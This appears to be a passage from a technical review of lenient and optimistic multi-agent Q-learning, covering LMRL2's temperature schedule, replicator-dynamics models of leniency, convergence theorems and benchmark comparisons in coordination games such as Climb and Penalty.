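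A larger θ makes the agent more lenient because, in Wei and Luke's formula, it lowers the chance that the agent updates on a low reward. At a temperature of 50, increasing θ to 10 reduces this chance from 2% to 0.2%. Wei and Luke write in one passage that a higher θ raises the initial chance of updating, which contradicts their formula for low rewards. The table shows the chance that an agent accepts a low reward after using an action a given number of times.

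| Uses of the action | LMRL | LMRL2, θ = 1 | LMRL2, θ = 10 | LMRL2, θ = 1,000 | LMRL2, θ = 10⁷ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 400 | 1% | 14% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 800 | 1% | 67% | 10% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 1,200 | 12% | 100% | 56% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 1,600 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 36% | 0% |
| 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |

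Because the temperature falls by a constant factor, each tenfold increase in θ delays the same change by about 460 uses. Wei and Luke set θ to 10⁷ for ordinary Climb, where an agent loses nothing by ignoring low rewards for thousands of rounds, and to 10 for the fully stochastic version, where it must eventually notice them. Palmer tried eight values of θ with three cooling rates. The best settings for the ordinary and partially stochastic versions did not overlap with the best settings for the fully stochastic one, so an agent can't tell how lenient to be without knowing how noisy its game is.

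LMRL2 has no special rule for breaking ties between equally good joint actions. In one run of the Penalty game with θ = 10⁷, both agents valued a and c at nearly 10 for thousands of rounds. At about round 6,500, agent 1 suddenly settled on a, and agent 2 did the same about 250 rounds later. Wei and Luke explain that when one agent starts to use an action more often, the other agent's mismatched action quickly becomes a bad choice.

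### The switch to greedy choice

LMRL2 agents explore by Boltzmann choice, using the mean temperature of their actions. When the mean falls below 2, they always take the highest-valued action. Wei and Luke added this switch to keep the exponentials in the Boltzmann formula from overflowing, but found that it also improved results in nearly all their games.

The switch helps because agents can lose their leniency while they are still exploring. Suppose two agents in Climb both value a at 11, b at 7 and c at 5. At a temperature of 2, Boltzmann selection picks a 84% of the time, so at least one agent strays from (a, a) in about 29% of rounds. With θ = 1, each agent learns from 39% of low rewards, and the resulting penalties can ruin its estimate for a. Wei and Luke call this optimal policy destruction. In a run of fully stochastic Climb without the switch, both agents valued a most highly after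 about 2,000 rounds but abandoned it for c at about round 2,500.

Using the mean temperature also prevents the agent from becoming greedy too soon. With three actions, the agent becomes greedy only once the temperatures add up to less than 6, which requires it to have chosen each action more than 420 times. It can still change its choice after that, because temperatures continue to fall and it keeps learning about its favourite action. Wei and Luke show a run in which an agent became greedy while action a was still undervalued. The values of the other actions then fell until the agent tried a again.

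Two agents usually switch to being greedy in different rounds, so one may still be exploring after the other has stopped. A few very low rewards after the switch can also lower the value of the best action.

### Keeping early states warm

In games with several states, an LMRL2 agent stores a value and a temperature for every action in every state. An action's value depends partly on the next state's value. If every play of the game begins in the same state and then branches, the agent visits the first state far more often than any later one. Its temperatures there would be low before it had learned the later states' values, and it would judge the first move while its partner was still making mistakes later in the game.

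Wei and Luke therefore pass some temperature backwards. After moving from state s to state s′, the agent sets

T(s, a) ← 0.995 × [0.9 T(s, a) + 0.1 T̄(s′)]

where T̄(s′) is the mean temperature of the actions in s′. If the action has cooled to 2 but the next state's mean is still 40, the new temperature is about 5.8. With θ = 1, the agent's chance of accepting a low reward for that action falls from 39% to 16%. When a move ends the game, the agent simply multiplies the temperature by 0.995.

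The same formula cools an action if the next state is colder. That looks undesirable, so Wei and Luke also tested a version in which later states could only warm earlier ones. It improved results in two games but did considerably worse in three. In one of these three, where chance decides which state follows, successful runs fell from 7,332 to 767 out of 10,000. Wei and Luke could not find a conclusive reason for the worse results.

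The 2025 survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* still presents lenient Q-learning with a separate temperature for each state and action.

### Why starting values matter

An ordinary Q-learner's starting values gradually lose their influence. A lenient learner quickly raises a starting value that is too low, because it accepts every reward above it, but it can't correct one that is too high until its leniency fades. During the first 800 uses of an action, an LMRL agent whose value for that action is too high accepts only about eight low rewards. Each moves the value a twentieth of the way toward the reward, so together they remove about a third of the overestimate. An LMRL2 agent with a large θ would remove almost none of it.

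In Climb, no reward exceeds 11. If all action values start at 8, the value of action a can still rise to 11 while those of b and c stay at 8, so the agent prefers a even though it overrates b and c. If all values start at 12, every reward is below them. The agent ignores nearly all rewards, so its actions stay tied and it chooses among them at random while their temperatures fall at about the same rate. By the time it begins to learn, it averages its rewards instead of ignoring the low ones, and its partner may still be choosing at random for the same reason. Wei and Luke found that LMRL2's success in Climb dropped quickly once the starting value rose above 10. High starting values, which encourage a single learner to explore, therefore hinder a lenient one.

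A starting value of 0 is no safer if the game has only negative rewards. Wei and Luke's default is to start every value at the lowest reward possible in the game, −30 in Climb, which the agent must know beforehand. Their alternative is to start every value at infinity, so that the agent must try each action once and replace its infinite value with the first reward it receives. In a noisy game, that first reward may be high by luck, and the agent will then keep the inflated value while it is lenient.

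### How a false favourite loses its place

All of this matters in the fully stochastic Climb game, because a lenient agent initially prefers b, which can bring the highest single reward, even though (a, a) is the best joint action on average.

Panait and colleagues plotted the values of two LMRL agents during one run. All values started near 0, and both agents came to value b at about 14. The calculation used for hysteretic values shows why. If agent 2 chooses at random and agent 1 accepts 1% of low rewards, agent 1's values settle at about 12.9 for b, 11.0 for a and 9.5 for c. Agent 2's values under the same conditions are 12.8 for b, 11.5 for c and 11.0 for a. Both agents therefore start to favor b, and once they play it together, its value approaches 13.9.

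But each use also cools b, so the agents ignore fewer of its low rewards. If both keep playing b and accept 17% of low rewards, its value settles at 14/1.17, or about 12. At 41% it settles at 9.9, and once they accept every reward it would fall to the true average of 7. As b loses its lead, the agents try other actions again. They don't switch at the same moment, so their actions often mismatch. When one agent plays a and the other plays b, half of the rewards are −65. If an LMRL agent accepts that reward for an action it values at 11, the value immediately falls by 3.8.

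All the estimates fall during this period, but the agents have used action a less than b, so its temperature is higher and they still ignore most of its low rewards. High rewards raise its value until both agents prefer it. As they play a together more often, the penalties become rarer, and the value of a settles near its true average of 11.

Palmer observed the same sequence with LMRL2, but also found that once action a has cooled too, further mismatches can destroy its value, and the agents may then be unable to return to it. He attributed many of these mismatches to the two agents using separate random numbers to decide whether to accept a low reward. One agent may accept several zeros for b and switch away from it while the other ignores them and keeps choosing it.

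In Palmer's proposed fix, Distributed-Lenient Q-learning, agents first choose actions at random and record only the highest reward for each. They then choose greedily and gradually become less lenient. In the synchronized version, both agents also use the same sequence of random numbers, so that they can abandon an overrated action in the same round. Palmer compared 100 runs of each version in fully stochastic Climb. Without synchronization, one agent played a while the other played b in about 0.85% of rounds between rounds 2,000 and 5,000. With synchronization, this never happened after the random period, but the agents had to agree on their random numbers before learning.

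## Why should leniency make the best outcome more likely?

In a single run, leniency succeeds or fails partly by luck. To find out whether it helps in general, theorists model each agent's choice probabilities as changing smoothly, at the average rate learning would change them, and work out where those probabilities end up. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to that outcome. If leniency helps, it should enlarge the basin of the best joint action.

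### Replicator dynamics

The standard equation for this comes from evolutionary biology. Let x_i be the probability that an agent takes action i, u_i the average reward of that action against the partner's current choices, and ū the agent's average reward over all its actions. Then

dx_i/dt = x_i (u_i − ū)

In biology, x_i is the share of a population that belongs to type i, and a type spreads when its fitness is above average. Similarly, a learner comes to choose actions more often if their rewards are above average.

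The link to learning is exact for Cross learning, a very simple rule that adjusts action probabilities directly and stores no value estimates. After an action earns a reward r between 0 and 1, the agent closes a fraction r of the gap between that action's probability and 1, and shrinks the other probabilities by the same fraction. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that this rule follows the replicator equation when the steps become infinitely small. Bloembergen and colleagues retrace the proof in their survey and also simulate learners that take a thousandth of each step. The simulated paths closely matched the equation in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a game of pure conflict.

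In the stag hunt, hunting stag together pays 1, hunting stag alone pays 0, and hunting hare always pays ⅔. Two agents that each hunt stag half the time both drift towards hare. If each hunted stag exactly two-thirds of the time, neither would change, but the smallest disturbance would send them towards both hunting stag or both hunting hare.

When the agents start from different probabilities, the result depends on whose incentive reverses first. Suppose agent 1 hunts stag 90% of the time and agent 2 only 40%. Agent 2 then gains by hunting stag more, while agent 1 gains by hunting it less. Agent 2's probability rises enough to reverse agent 1's incentive before agent 1's probability falls too far, so both end up hunting stag. Had agent 2 started at 30%, both would have ended up hunting hare. If x and y are the two starting probabilities, the boundary between the basins is the curve x² + xy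 + y² = x + y, and only 26% of all starting points lie on the stag side.

### The highest of κ rewards

*Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008) adds leniency to the replicator equation. Its lenient agent collects κ rewards for an action and learns only from the highest, so a higher κ means more leniency. In the equation, the expected maximum of κ rewards replaces the average reward u_i.

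To write this down, let r_ij be the reward when the agent plays i and its partner plays j, and let y_j be the probability of j. Let L_j be the probability that the partner's action gives a reward of at most r_ij, S_j the probability that it gives strictly less, and E_j the probability that it gives exactly r_ij. Then

u_i = Σ_j r_ij · (y_j / E_j) · (L_j^κ − S_j^κ)

The highest of κ rewards is at most r_ij when all κ are, which happens with probability L_j^κ. Subtracting S_j^κ, the probability that all κ are below r_ij, leaves the probability that the highest equals r_ij. The fraction y_j / E_j divides this probability among partner actions that give the same reward. With κ = 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary average.

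If an agent plays action a in Climb with a partner that chooses at random, and κ = 3, the highest of its three rewards is 11 with probability 19/27, 0 with probability 7/27 and −30 with probability 1/27. The expected highest reward is therefore 6.63. The table shows how the ranking of the actions changes with κ.

| κ | a, either agent | b, agent 1 | c, agent 1 | b, agent 2 | c, agent 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
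| 1 | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 | −7.67 | 3.67 |
| 2 | 2.78 | 2.56 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 5.00 |
| 3 | 6.63 | 5.37 | 3.52 | 3.81 | 5.52 |
| 5 | 9.43 | 6.72 | 4.34 | 5.95 | 5.85 |
| 10 | 10.81 | 6.98 | 4.91 | 6.88 | 5.98 |

With two rewards per update, agent 1 is indifferent between a and c, and agent 2 still prefers c. With three, both agents rank a first.

The stag hunt has only two actions, so its basins are easier to calculate. If the partner hunts stag with probability p, the best of κ stag hunts pays 0 only when the partner was absent every time, which has probability (1 − p)^κ. Stag therefore looks better than hare when 1 − (1 − p)^κ exceeds ⅔, or

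p > 1 − (⅓)^(1/κ)

The table's last column gives the share of starting points from which two equally lenient agents, learning at the same speed, end up hunting stag together. This share comes from solving the lenient replicator equation without exploration.

| κ | Stag looks better once the partner hunts it with probability above | Starting points that lead to stag |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.67 | 26% |
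| 2 | 0.42 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 86% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 95% |

The second reward makes the largest difference. Once both agents hunt stag more than two-thirds of the time, they no longer need leniency, because hunting stag then has the higher average reward too.

Panait and colleagues modelled both cooperative coevolution and Q-learning, and mapped the basins for two benchmark coordination games. They concluded that the choice of algorithm hardly mattered and that performance depended mainly on the level of leniency. There is reason to expect this in games like the stag hunt, because a wide range of learning rules share the same basins in symmetric games with two actions, as Golman and Page (2009) note in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*. But they also constructed symmetric games with three actions in which the basins under two standard rules hardly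 overlap, so the choice of algorithm can matter a great deal in some other games.

### The convergence theorem

The 2008 paper also contains a convergence proof for two populations. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* extends it to any number of them and sets out the conditions:

- There is a single best joint action.
- Every possible mix of actions is equally likely as a starting point.
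- Populations are infinitely large, so sampling error plays no part.
- Each candidate's score is its expected highest reward over N random sets of partners, so N plays the role of κ.
- The next generation comes from tournaments, in which H candidates drawn at random compete and the one with the highest score wins. H must be at least 2.

The theorem then states that for any ε above 0 there is a number N_ε such that, with N_ε or more samples, the populations converge to the best joint action with probability greater than 1 − ε.

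The small probability ε covers unlucky starts, in which some population contains almost none of the right action, meaning its part of the best joint action. From any other start, the right action's score approaches the highest reward in the game as N grows, because at least one sample almost certainly includes the right partner. Every other action can score at most the second-highest reward, so with enough samples the right action scores above them all and wins every tournament it enters. In tournaments of two, a share of 33% would grow to 56%, 80% and then 96% over three generations. A larger share in one population makes the right action easier to recognize in the others, so it can't lose its lead.

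For Climb, the proof's inequality gives actual numbers. The highest reward is 11, the second-highest is 7 and the worst penalty is −30. If the partner plays a with probability y, action a certainly scores best when

11 − 41 (1 − y)^κ > 7

If the partner starts by choosing at random, six rewards are enough. The inequality also implies that the basin of (a, a) contains at least (4/41)^(4/κ) of all starting points, which is 39% for κ = 10, 63% for κ = 20 and 91% for κ = 100. The true basin is larger because the inequality assumes the worst case throughout. The argument also applies to the replicator equation, where the share of the action with the highest payoff always grows.

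The requirement is much harder to meet with more agents, because all the partners must play their parts in the same sample. If every agent starts by choosing at random among three actions and the rewards are as in Climb, the inequality requires 6 samples with two agents, 20 with three and 62 with four. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* also tests an algorithm built directly from the theorem, using strings of 100 bits with a separate population for each bit. On a problem that rewards correct blocks of five bits, the algorithm got stuck below the best score with eight samples per candidate. It reached the best score when it moved only 5% of the way towards each new generation, but it used many evaluations. The proof would require far more than eight samples for 100 populations, so the theorem is a poor guide to how many samples a real problem needs.

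*Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2010) also proves convergence to the best solution in an extended model, if the algorithm is "properly set" and has enough resources. With κ = 10, an independent learner plays an action ten times before each update to that action's value.

The Penalty game falls outside the theorem because it has two best joint actions, (a, a) and (c, c), both worth 10. Leniency still makes the safe action b less attractive than a or c. Against a random partner, keeping the higher of two rewards per update raises the values of a and c from 0 to 4.44, and that of b only from 0.67 to 1.11. But too much leniency makes it harder to choose between a and c. Suppose the partner has given up b and plays a 40% of the time and c 60%. An agent that averages its rewards values c at 2 and a at −2, so it has a clear reason to choose c. With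 κ = 10, the values are 9.998 and 9.88, so the agent can hardly tell which action its partner favours. This fits Wei and Luke's results, in which very lenient agents spent thousands of rounds undecided in this game.

### The price of leniency in noisy games

When the game itself is noisy, the highest of several rewards is an overestimate that no amount of learning by the partner will make true. In partially stochastic Climb, where (b, b) pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, the expected highest of κ such rewards is 14 (1 − ½^κ):

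| κ | Expected highest reward |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 10.50 |
| 3 | 12.25 |
| 5 | 13.56 |
| 10 | 13.99 |

With two rewards per update, (b, b) still looks slightly worse than the certain 11 from (a, a), but with three it looks better, and agents that have settled on (b, b) have no reason to leave. Yet agent 2 needs at least three rewards to rank a above c when its partner chooses at random. No fixed κ therefore works both before and after the partner has settled, just as no fixed ratio of learning rates worked for hysteretic agents.

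The theorem guarantees convergence for any large enough fixed κ in a game without noise, where staying lenient forever carries no penalty. It doesn't cover a κ that starts large and then falls.

### Where the algorithm departs from the model

The equations for Q-learning need one more term, because a Q-learner that makes Boltzmann choices never stops exploring until its temperature reaches zero. Bloembergen and colleagues give the version that Tuyls and others derived in 2003 for a constant temperature T and a learning rate α:

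dx_i/dt = (α x_i / T)(u_i − ū) − α x_i (ln x_i − Σ_k x_k ln x_k)

The first part is the replicator equation, which runs faster at low temperatures. The second represents exploration and pushes all the probabilities towards equality. In the stag hunt at a temperature of 0.1, for example, two ordinary learners that have settled on stag still choose hare in about 6% of rounds. The lenient version replaces u_i with the expected value of the highest of κ rewards.

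In *Empirical and Theoretical Support for Lenient Learning* (2011), Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls objected that actual lenient Q-learners do not behave like this. The equation assumes that an agent updates the values of all its actions equally often, but a Q-learner updates only the value of the action it has just taken. With κ = 5, an agent that hunts stag in one round out of ten updates its value for stag about once every 50 rounds, and its value for hare about once every six.

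This makes the starting values important. If both values start too low, the value of hare rises sooner because the agent hunts hare more often, which leads it to hunt hare even more. If both start too high, the value of hare falls sooner, and the agent turns to stag. Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls ran lenient Q-learners in the stag hunt from low, neutral and high starting values, and plotted their paths over the model's predicted paths. The learners' paths deviated considerably from the predictions and differed from one setting to another. The model also predicted more desirable behaviour than the algorithm produced.

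They repaired the algorithm and left the model alone. Lenient Frequency Adjusted Q-learning, or LFAQ, divides the learning rate by the probability of the action. Leaving out future rewards, the update is

Q(i) ← Q(i) + (α / x_i) [r_max − Q(i)]

where r_max is the highest of the last κ rewards for action i. An action that the agent chooses a tenth as often takes steps ten times as large, so on average all the values move at the same pace. In the stag hunt, LFAQ followed the predicted paths from all three sets of starting values. When both agents used it, the basin of the shared stag was larger than for the same algorithm without leniency. Bloembergen (2015), in *Multi-agent learning dynamics*, found that leniency also improved coordination when agents played the stag hunt with their neighbours in a network.

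With this correction, a value overshoots the reward when its action's probability falls below α, because the step is then larger than the whole distance to the reward. The learning rate therefore has to be very small, which slows learning, and κ slows it further. The survey cites two proofs that plain frequency-adjusted learning converges to the neighbourhood of a Nash equilibrium as the temperature falls, both limited to two agents with two actions each. Bloembergen, Kaisers and Tuyls call leniency "the preferable and safe choice" in cooperative learning, but their experiments used two small games without noise, where leniency does the least harm.

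### Optimism as a taste for risk

An agent that prefers 14 or 0 to a certain 11 resembles a gambler, and economists have long had mathematics for gamblers. Zhang and colleagues use it to give optimism a general definition. Their agents evaluate a joint policy π, meaning the probabilities of all the joint actions, by imagining that the team may shift to a better policy q at a price that grows with the distance between the two. In a repeated game, the optimistic value is

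V = max over q of { Σ_a q(a) r(a) − (1/β) Σ_a q(a) ln [q(a) / π(a)] }

where a runs over joint actions and β sets the degree of optimism. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q departs from π. The maximum has a simple form:

V = (1/β) ln Σ_a π(a) e^(β r(a))

When β is close to 0, shifting is penalised so heavily that V is almost the ordinary average. For small β, V is roughly that average plus β/2 times the variance, so higher variance raises a policy's value, whereas a cautious investor would count it against the policy. When β is very large, V approaches the best reward that π could bring.

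If both agents choose at random in Climb, their average payoff is −3.44, while the optimistic value with β = 0.2 is 4.50. The imagined policy q plays (a, a) 41% of the time, compared with 11% when the agents choose at random, and almost never incurs the penalty of −30.

An independent learner can estimate its own part of this without seeing the partner's actions. In a repeated game, it keeps a running average of e^(βr) for each of its actions. With β = 0.2, rewards of 11, 0 and −30 enter the average as 9.03, 1 and 0.002, so a reward of −30 counts against an action hardly more than a reward of 0 does. Both agents then rank a first against a random partner, but with β = 0.1, agent 2 still prefers c. Unlike κ, β depends on the units of reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying β by ten.

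Zhang and colleagues extend the definition to games with several states and prove a policy-gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which an agent should adjust its probabilities to increase V. They also prove that if every state can occur at the start, a policy without randomness is a resting point of this adjustment exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. This guarantee is weaker than the one for lenient coevolution, because (b, b) is also an equilibrium in Climb, and agents can come to rest there however optimistic they are. The proof also shows that optimism disappears by itself as the agents settle. Once π contains no randomness, any shift away from it carries an infinite penalty, so the optimistic value equals the ordinary one.

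The definition also treats luck differently than κ does. The optimistic value allows for better actions by the agents, but it uses the ordinary average where chance decides the next state. In principle this separates a partner's mistakes from noise in the game, which no independent learner discussed so far could do. But the version for independent learners is only correct if each joint action in a given state always leads to the same next state. A learner that averages e^(βr) over individual rewards will treat a high reward due to luck the same as one due to a partner's good action. For the gamble between 14 and 0, its estimate is 10.8 with β = 0.2, just below the certain 11, and 12.6 with β = 0.5, well above it.

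Zhang and colleagues ran two tests. In the first, each of two agents moves around a ring of four positions, and the reward depends on where both are. The best place is (2, 2), but the team receives a penalty of −10 if an agent strays from it. Staying at (4, 4) is a worse equilibrium, but such mistakes do less harm there. Ordinary agents spent most of their time at (4, 4), while optimistic agents spent most of theirs at (2, 2). The agents used exact values in this test, so it supports the objective but doesn't show whether agents can learn those values from experience.

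In the second test, two agents learned from experience to keep a ball centred on a table that they tilt together. The scores are averages over ten runs:

| Method | Mean score | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Optimistic, β = 0.04 | 169.2 | 1.6 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.01 | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.003 | 168.1 | 2.5 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 167.1 | 4.1 |

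Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method consistently outperforms the other two. The three methods rank in the order they predicted, and the scores rise with β. But the best version leads hysteretic learning by only 1.3 points and ordinary Q-learning by 2.1, and scores vary between runs by about as much. With ten runs each, neither lead reaches two standard errors. Ordinary Q-learning already reaches almost 99% of the best method's score, so optimism has little room to improve results on ball balancing.

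## How well do these learners do in small cooperative games?

Lenient learners paired with copies of themselves nearly always find the best joint action in small games without noise. Simpler optimistic learners do too, so leniency is an advantage mainly in noisy games. All these learners store their values in tables, with one entry per action or per state-action pair.

### The first tests

In the coevolution tests by Panait and colleagues, the averages for the game with two peaks combine runs that climbed the higher peak with runs that climbed the lower one. If every run ended at the top of one of the peaks, the average of 960 with a single partner would mean that about 10% of the 250 runs reached the higher top. The average of 1,047 with a schedule that dropped from ten partners to two would mean that 97% did. The reported standard deviations, 30.6 and 16.5, are close to what these splits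 would produce. With ten partners throughout, the standard deviation was too small for every run to have ended at one of the two tops. Some of those runs had probably found the higher peak but run out of generations before reaching its top.

On the other four functions the highest possible reward is 1,000, and every method averaged within one point of it:

| Function | Best average with a fixed number of partners | Fading schedule |
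|---|---:|---:|
| **Rosenbrock-like** | 999.951 (7 partners) | 999.987 |
| **Griewangk** | 999.9955 (8 partners) | 999.9957 |
| **Booth** | 999.945 (2 partners) | 999.997 |
| **Rastrigin** | 999.306 (3 partners) | 999.258 |

The schedule's significant leads, on the Rosenbrock-like and Booth functions, are small in absolute terms. On Booth, using extra partners throughout the run hurt performance, and runs with ten partners averaged only 999.877. The program picked partners by tournament, a shortcut that may have favoured the schedule because, as Panait and colleagues acknowledge, it could make extra partners less useful late in a run.

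Over ten batches of 1,000 runs, Panait and colleagues' reinforcement learner, LMRL, ended at the best joint action in an average of 992 runs per batch in Climb, 999 in partially stochastic Climb and 935 in fully stochastic Climb. In the Penalty game, it always reached one of the two best joint actions, each about half the time. FMQ reached the best joint action in only about 40% of runs in fully stochastic Climb, even after an extensive search for good settings. LMRL used the same settings in all four games, whereas later comparisons seldom required any method to do so.

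### Twelve games

Wei and Luke ran the largest comparison. They tested LMRL2 against five other algorithms in twelve games, and also against FMQ in the four repeated games. Each algorithm played each game 10,000 times, with settings tuned for that game by hand and by automated search. One of the five, WoLF-PHC, is a method for games of any kind. It changes its action probabilities slowly when it is doing better than its own average policy and quickly when it is doing worse.

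The table shows how many runs ended with a correct policy, meaning one that plays optimally from the game's starting state. "RO" stands for relative overgeneralization.

| Game | Noise | LMRL2 | Q-learning | Distributed | Hysteretic | WoLF-PHC | SOoN | FMQ |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Climb** | none | 9,999 | 1,661 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 387 | 10,000 | 9,956 |
| **Penalty** | none | 9,999 | 9,997 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,951 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
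| **Boutilier** | none | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,998 | 9,996 | – |
| **Gradient 1** | none | 10,000 | 8,695 | 9,999 | 9,926 | 2,335 | 9,986 | – |
| **Heaven and Hell** | none | 10,000 | 9,942 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,975 | – |
| **RO 1** | none | 10,000 | 3,350 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,280 | 10,000 | – |
| **RO 2** | none | 10,000 | 514 | 9,258 | 10,000 | 512 | 10,000 | – |
| **Partially stochastic Climb** | one reward | 9,930 | 1,820 | 2,821 | 7,454 | 391 | 9,995 | 9,857 |
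| **Fully stochastic Climb** | all rewards | 9,016 | 1,763 | 3,874 | 2,558 | 676 | 8,723 | 3,894 |
| **Gradient 2** | all rewards | 9,997 | 5,995 | 1,266 | 5,609 | 5,897 | 6,770 | – |
| **Common Interest** | next state | 9,971 | 9,942 | 2,080 | 9,990 | 9,968 | 9,896 | – |
| **RO 3** | next state | 7,332 | 5,337 | 2,272 | 2,737 | 2,769 | 5,171 | – |

Distributed Q-learning, which keeps only the best result, succeeded in over 92% of runs in each of the seven games without noise and in fewer than 40% in each of the five with noise. LMRL2 had at least 9,999 successes in every noise-free game and more than 7,300 in every noisy one. Hysteretic learners, which have a fixed degree of optimism, were almost perfect without noise but did worse than ordinary Q-learning in Gradient 2 and RO 3.

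In RO 3, chance makes both average and maximum rewards poor guides to the best action. The first move gives no reward but may lead to a state where the agents can get a reward of 10 by coordinating. If both agents play a, they reach that state half the time. If both play c, they reach it 40% of the time, and the other pairs of b and c reach it 30% of the time. If only one plays a, they never reach it. With a random partner, a leads to the good state in 17% of rounds, b in 20% and c in 23%, so a learner that uses averages prefers c. A learner that uses maxima can't tell the actions apart, because each is sometimes followed by the full 10. To settle on a, a learner has to ignore its partner's mismatches early on and later notice the difference between the 50% chance when both play a and the 40% chance when both play c.

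In Wei and Luke's statistical tests, LMRL2 was in the top group for correct policies in eleven of the twelve games, and SOoN, the runner-up, in eight. LMRL2's lead is narrower than this tally makes it look, because even small differences are significant with 10,000 runs per method, and most of the games are easy for several methods. LMRL2 missed the top group only in partially stochastic Climb, where it succeeded in 99.3% of runs and SOoN in 99.95%. It beat every rival by a wide margin only in Gradient 2 and RO 3, both of which Wei and Luke devised themselves, and it led SOoN by about three percentage points in fully stochastic Climb.

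The comparison also omits the original LMRL. In fully stochastic Climb, LMRL's earlier success rate of 93.5% is higher than LMRL2's 90.2%, although LMRL played half as many rounds and had no special tuning for that game. In ordinary Climb, LMRL2 does slightly better, with 99.99% against 99.2%. These results give little evidence that LMRL2 improves on LMRL in repeated games. LMRL2's clearer gain is that it also handles games with several states.

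### Right on the path, wrong elsewhere

A pair of agents can play optimally from the start and still not know what to do in states that it normally never visits. Wei and Luke therefore also counted complete policies, which choose the best joint action in every state. In five games these counts differ from the counts of correct policies:

| Game | LMRL2 | Q-learning | Distributed | Hysteretic | WoLF-PHC | SOoN |
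|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Gradient 1** | 8,407 | 8,609 | 9,999 | 9,925 | 2,329 | 8,966 |
| **Gradient 2** | 548 | 2,430 | 0 | 157 | 5,147 | 3,329 |
| **Heaven and Hell** | 9,991 | 8,289 | 10,000 | 9,848 | 9,954 | 9,530 |
| **RO 1** | 9,368 | 3,350 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,943 | 9,877 |
| **RO 2** | 9,999 | 2 | 9,258 | 9,897 | 2 | 9,924 |

LMRL2's drop from correct to complete policies is largest in Gradient 2, from 9,997 to 548. The two Gradient games have thirteen states and last three moves. The best path gives average rewards of 0, 0 and 30, while a more tempting one gives 2, 8 and 10. Once LMRL2 agents have found the best path, they mostly stay on it. Palmer suggests that they visit the other branches too rarely for their temperatures there to fall, so their values in those states never settle at the true averages.

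Agents need a complete policy, which also covers states off their usual path, only if they might leave that path or start somewhere else, as a robot might if someone moved it. LMRL2 was in the top group for complete policies in eight games, two more than Distributed Q-learning. Halving LMRL2's learning rate raised its number of complete policies to 9,207 in Gradient 1 and 9,750 in RO 1, still fewer than Distributed Q-learning in both.

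### How exploration ruins a good policy

Exploration can also make agents abandon an optimal joint action after they have found it. Palmer tested this with ordinary Q-learners in a four-agent Penalty game where a mismatch between a and c carries a penalty of 100. He made all four agents play a in the first round, so they began at an optimal joint action. When each agent explored in one round out of ten, they ended up at a worse joint action. Even when each explored only once in a thousand rounds, raising the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.1 markedly reduced the number of successful runs.

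The size of the penalty probably explains that last result. Suppose an agent values action a at 10. At a learning rate of 0.05, one penalty of −100 lowers this value to 4.5, which is still above the untried actions' starting value of 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value falls to −1, so a single mistake by a partner is enough to make the agent abandon a. A hysteretic agent that learns from bad results at a rate of 0.01 would lower the value only to 8.9.

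LMRL2's switch to greedy choice helps to protect lenient agents from this. Wei and Luke measured its effect by varying the temperature at which the agents switch. The share of runs that lost a good policy and the share that ended with a wrong one rose and fell together, and both were low when the switch came at a temperature of 2. When the agents cooled too fast, the two shares diverged because more runs ended with a wrong policy without ever having had a good one. In those runs, leniency faded before the value of the best action had risen far enough.

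Cooling slowly makes learning take longer. Wei and Luke acknowledge that LMRL2 is not particularly fast, and they set the length of every run by the slowest method, at 15,000 rounds in the repeated games and 30,000 or 40,000 in the others. They were interested in the final result of learning, so their counts leave out the reward that agents lose while learning. An agent that has to work while it learns might do better with a method that settles sooner.

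### What other groups found

Researchers usually test their own methods against others and have more reason to tune their own well. Matignon and colleagues, who invented hysteretic Q-learning and the improved FMQ that SOoN extends, left lenient learners out of their 2012 survey because they found them too hard to tune. In their tests, the improved FMQ did best in the repeated games. Palmer later re-ran most of the algorithms, running each of many settings 1,000 times. He belonged to neither group, but he had worked with Tuyls and Bloembergen, who helped develop the theory of leniency, and he went on to propose his own lenient method.

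The table compares success rates in the three versions of Climb. The SOoN rows refer to the improved FMQ, which is SOoN's form for repeated games.

| Learner and game | Wei and Luke | Matignon and colleagues | Palmer's best setting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Q-learning, Climb** | 17% | 16% | over 20% |
| **Hysteretic, partially stochastic** | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| **Hysteretic, fully stochastic** | 26% | 0% | over 30% |
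| **SOoN, partially stochastic** | nearly 100% | 100% | 99% |
| **SOoN, fully stochastic** | 87% | 58% | 65% |
| **LMRL2, partially stochastic** | 99% | – | 100% |
| **LMRL2, fully stochastic** | 90% | – | 90% |

Palmer reproduced the results for LMRL2 but not the 87% for SOoN. He got 37% with the same settings and 65% at best, close to the 58% that SOoN's inventors reported. LMRL2's lead in fully stochastic Climb may therefore be larger than Wei and Luke reported. LMRL2's 73% in RO 3 was harder to reproduce. Palmer could not match it with the starting values of 0 that Wei and Luke prescribe, but he reached 70.5% by starting at 10, the highest reward in the game, and did better still with a lower learning rate.

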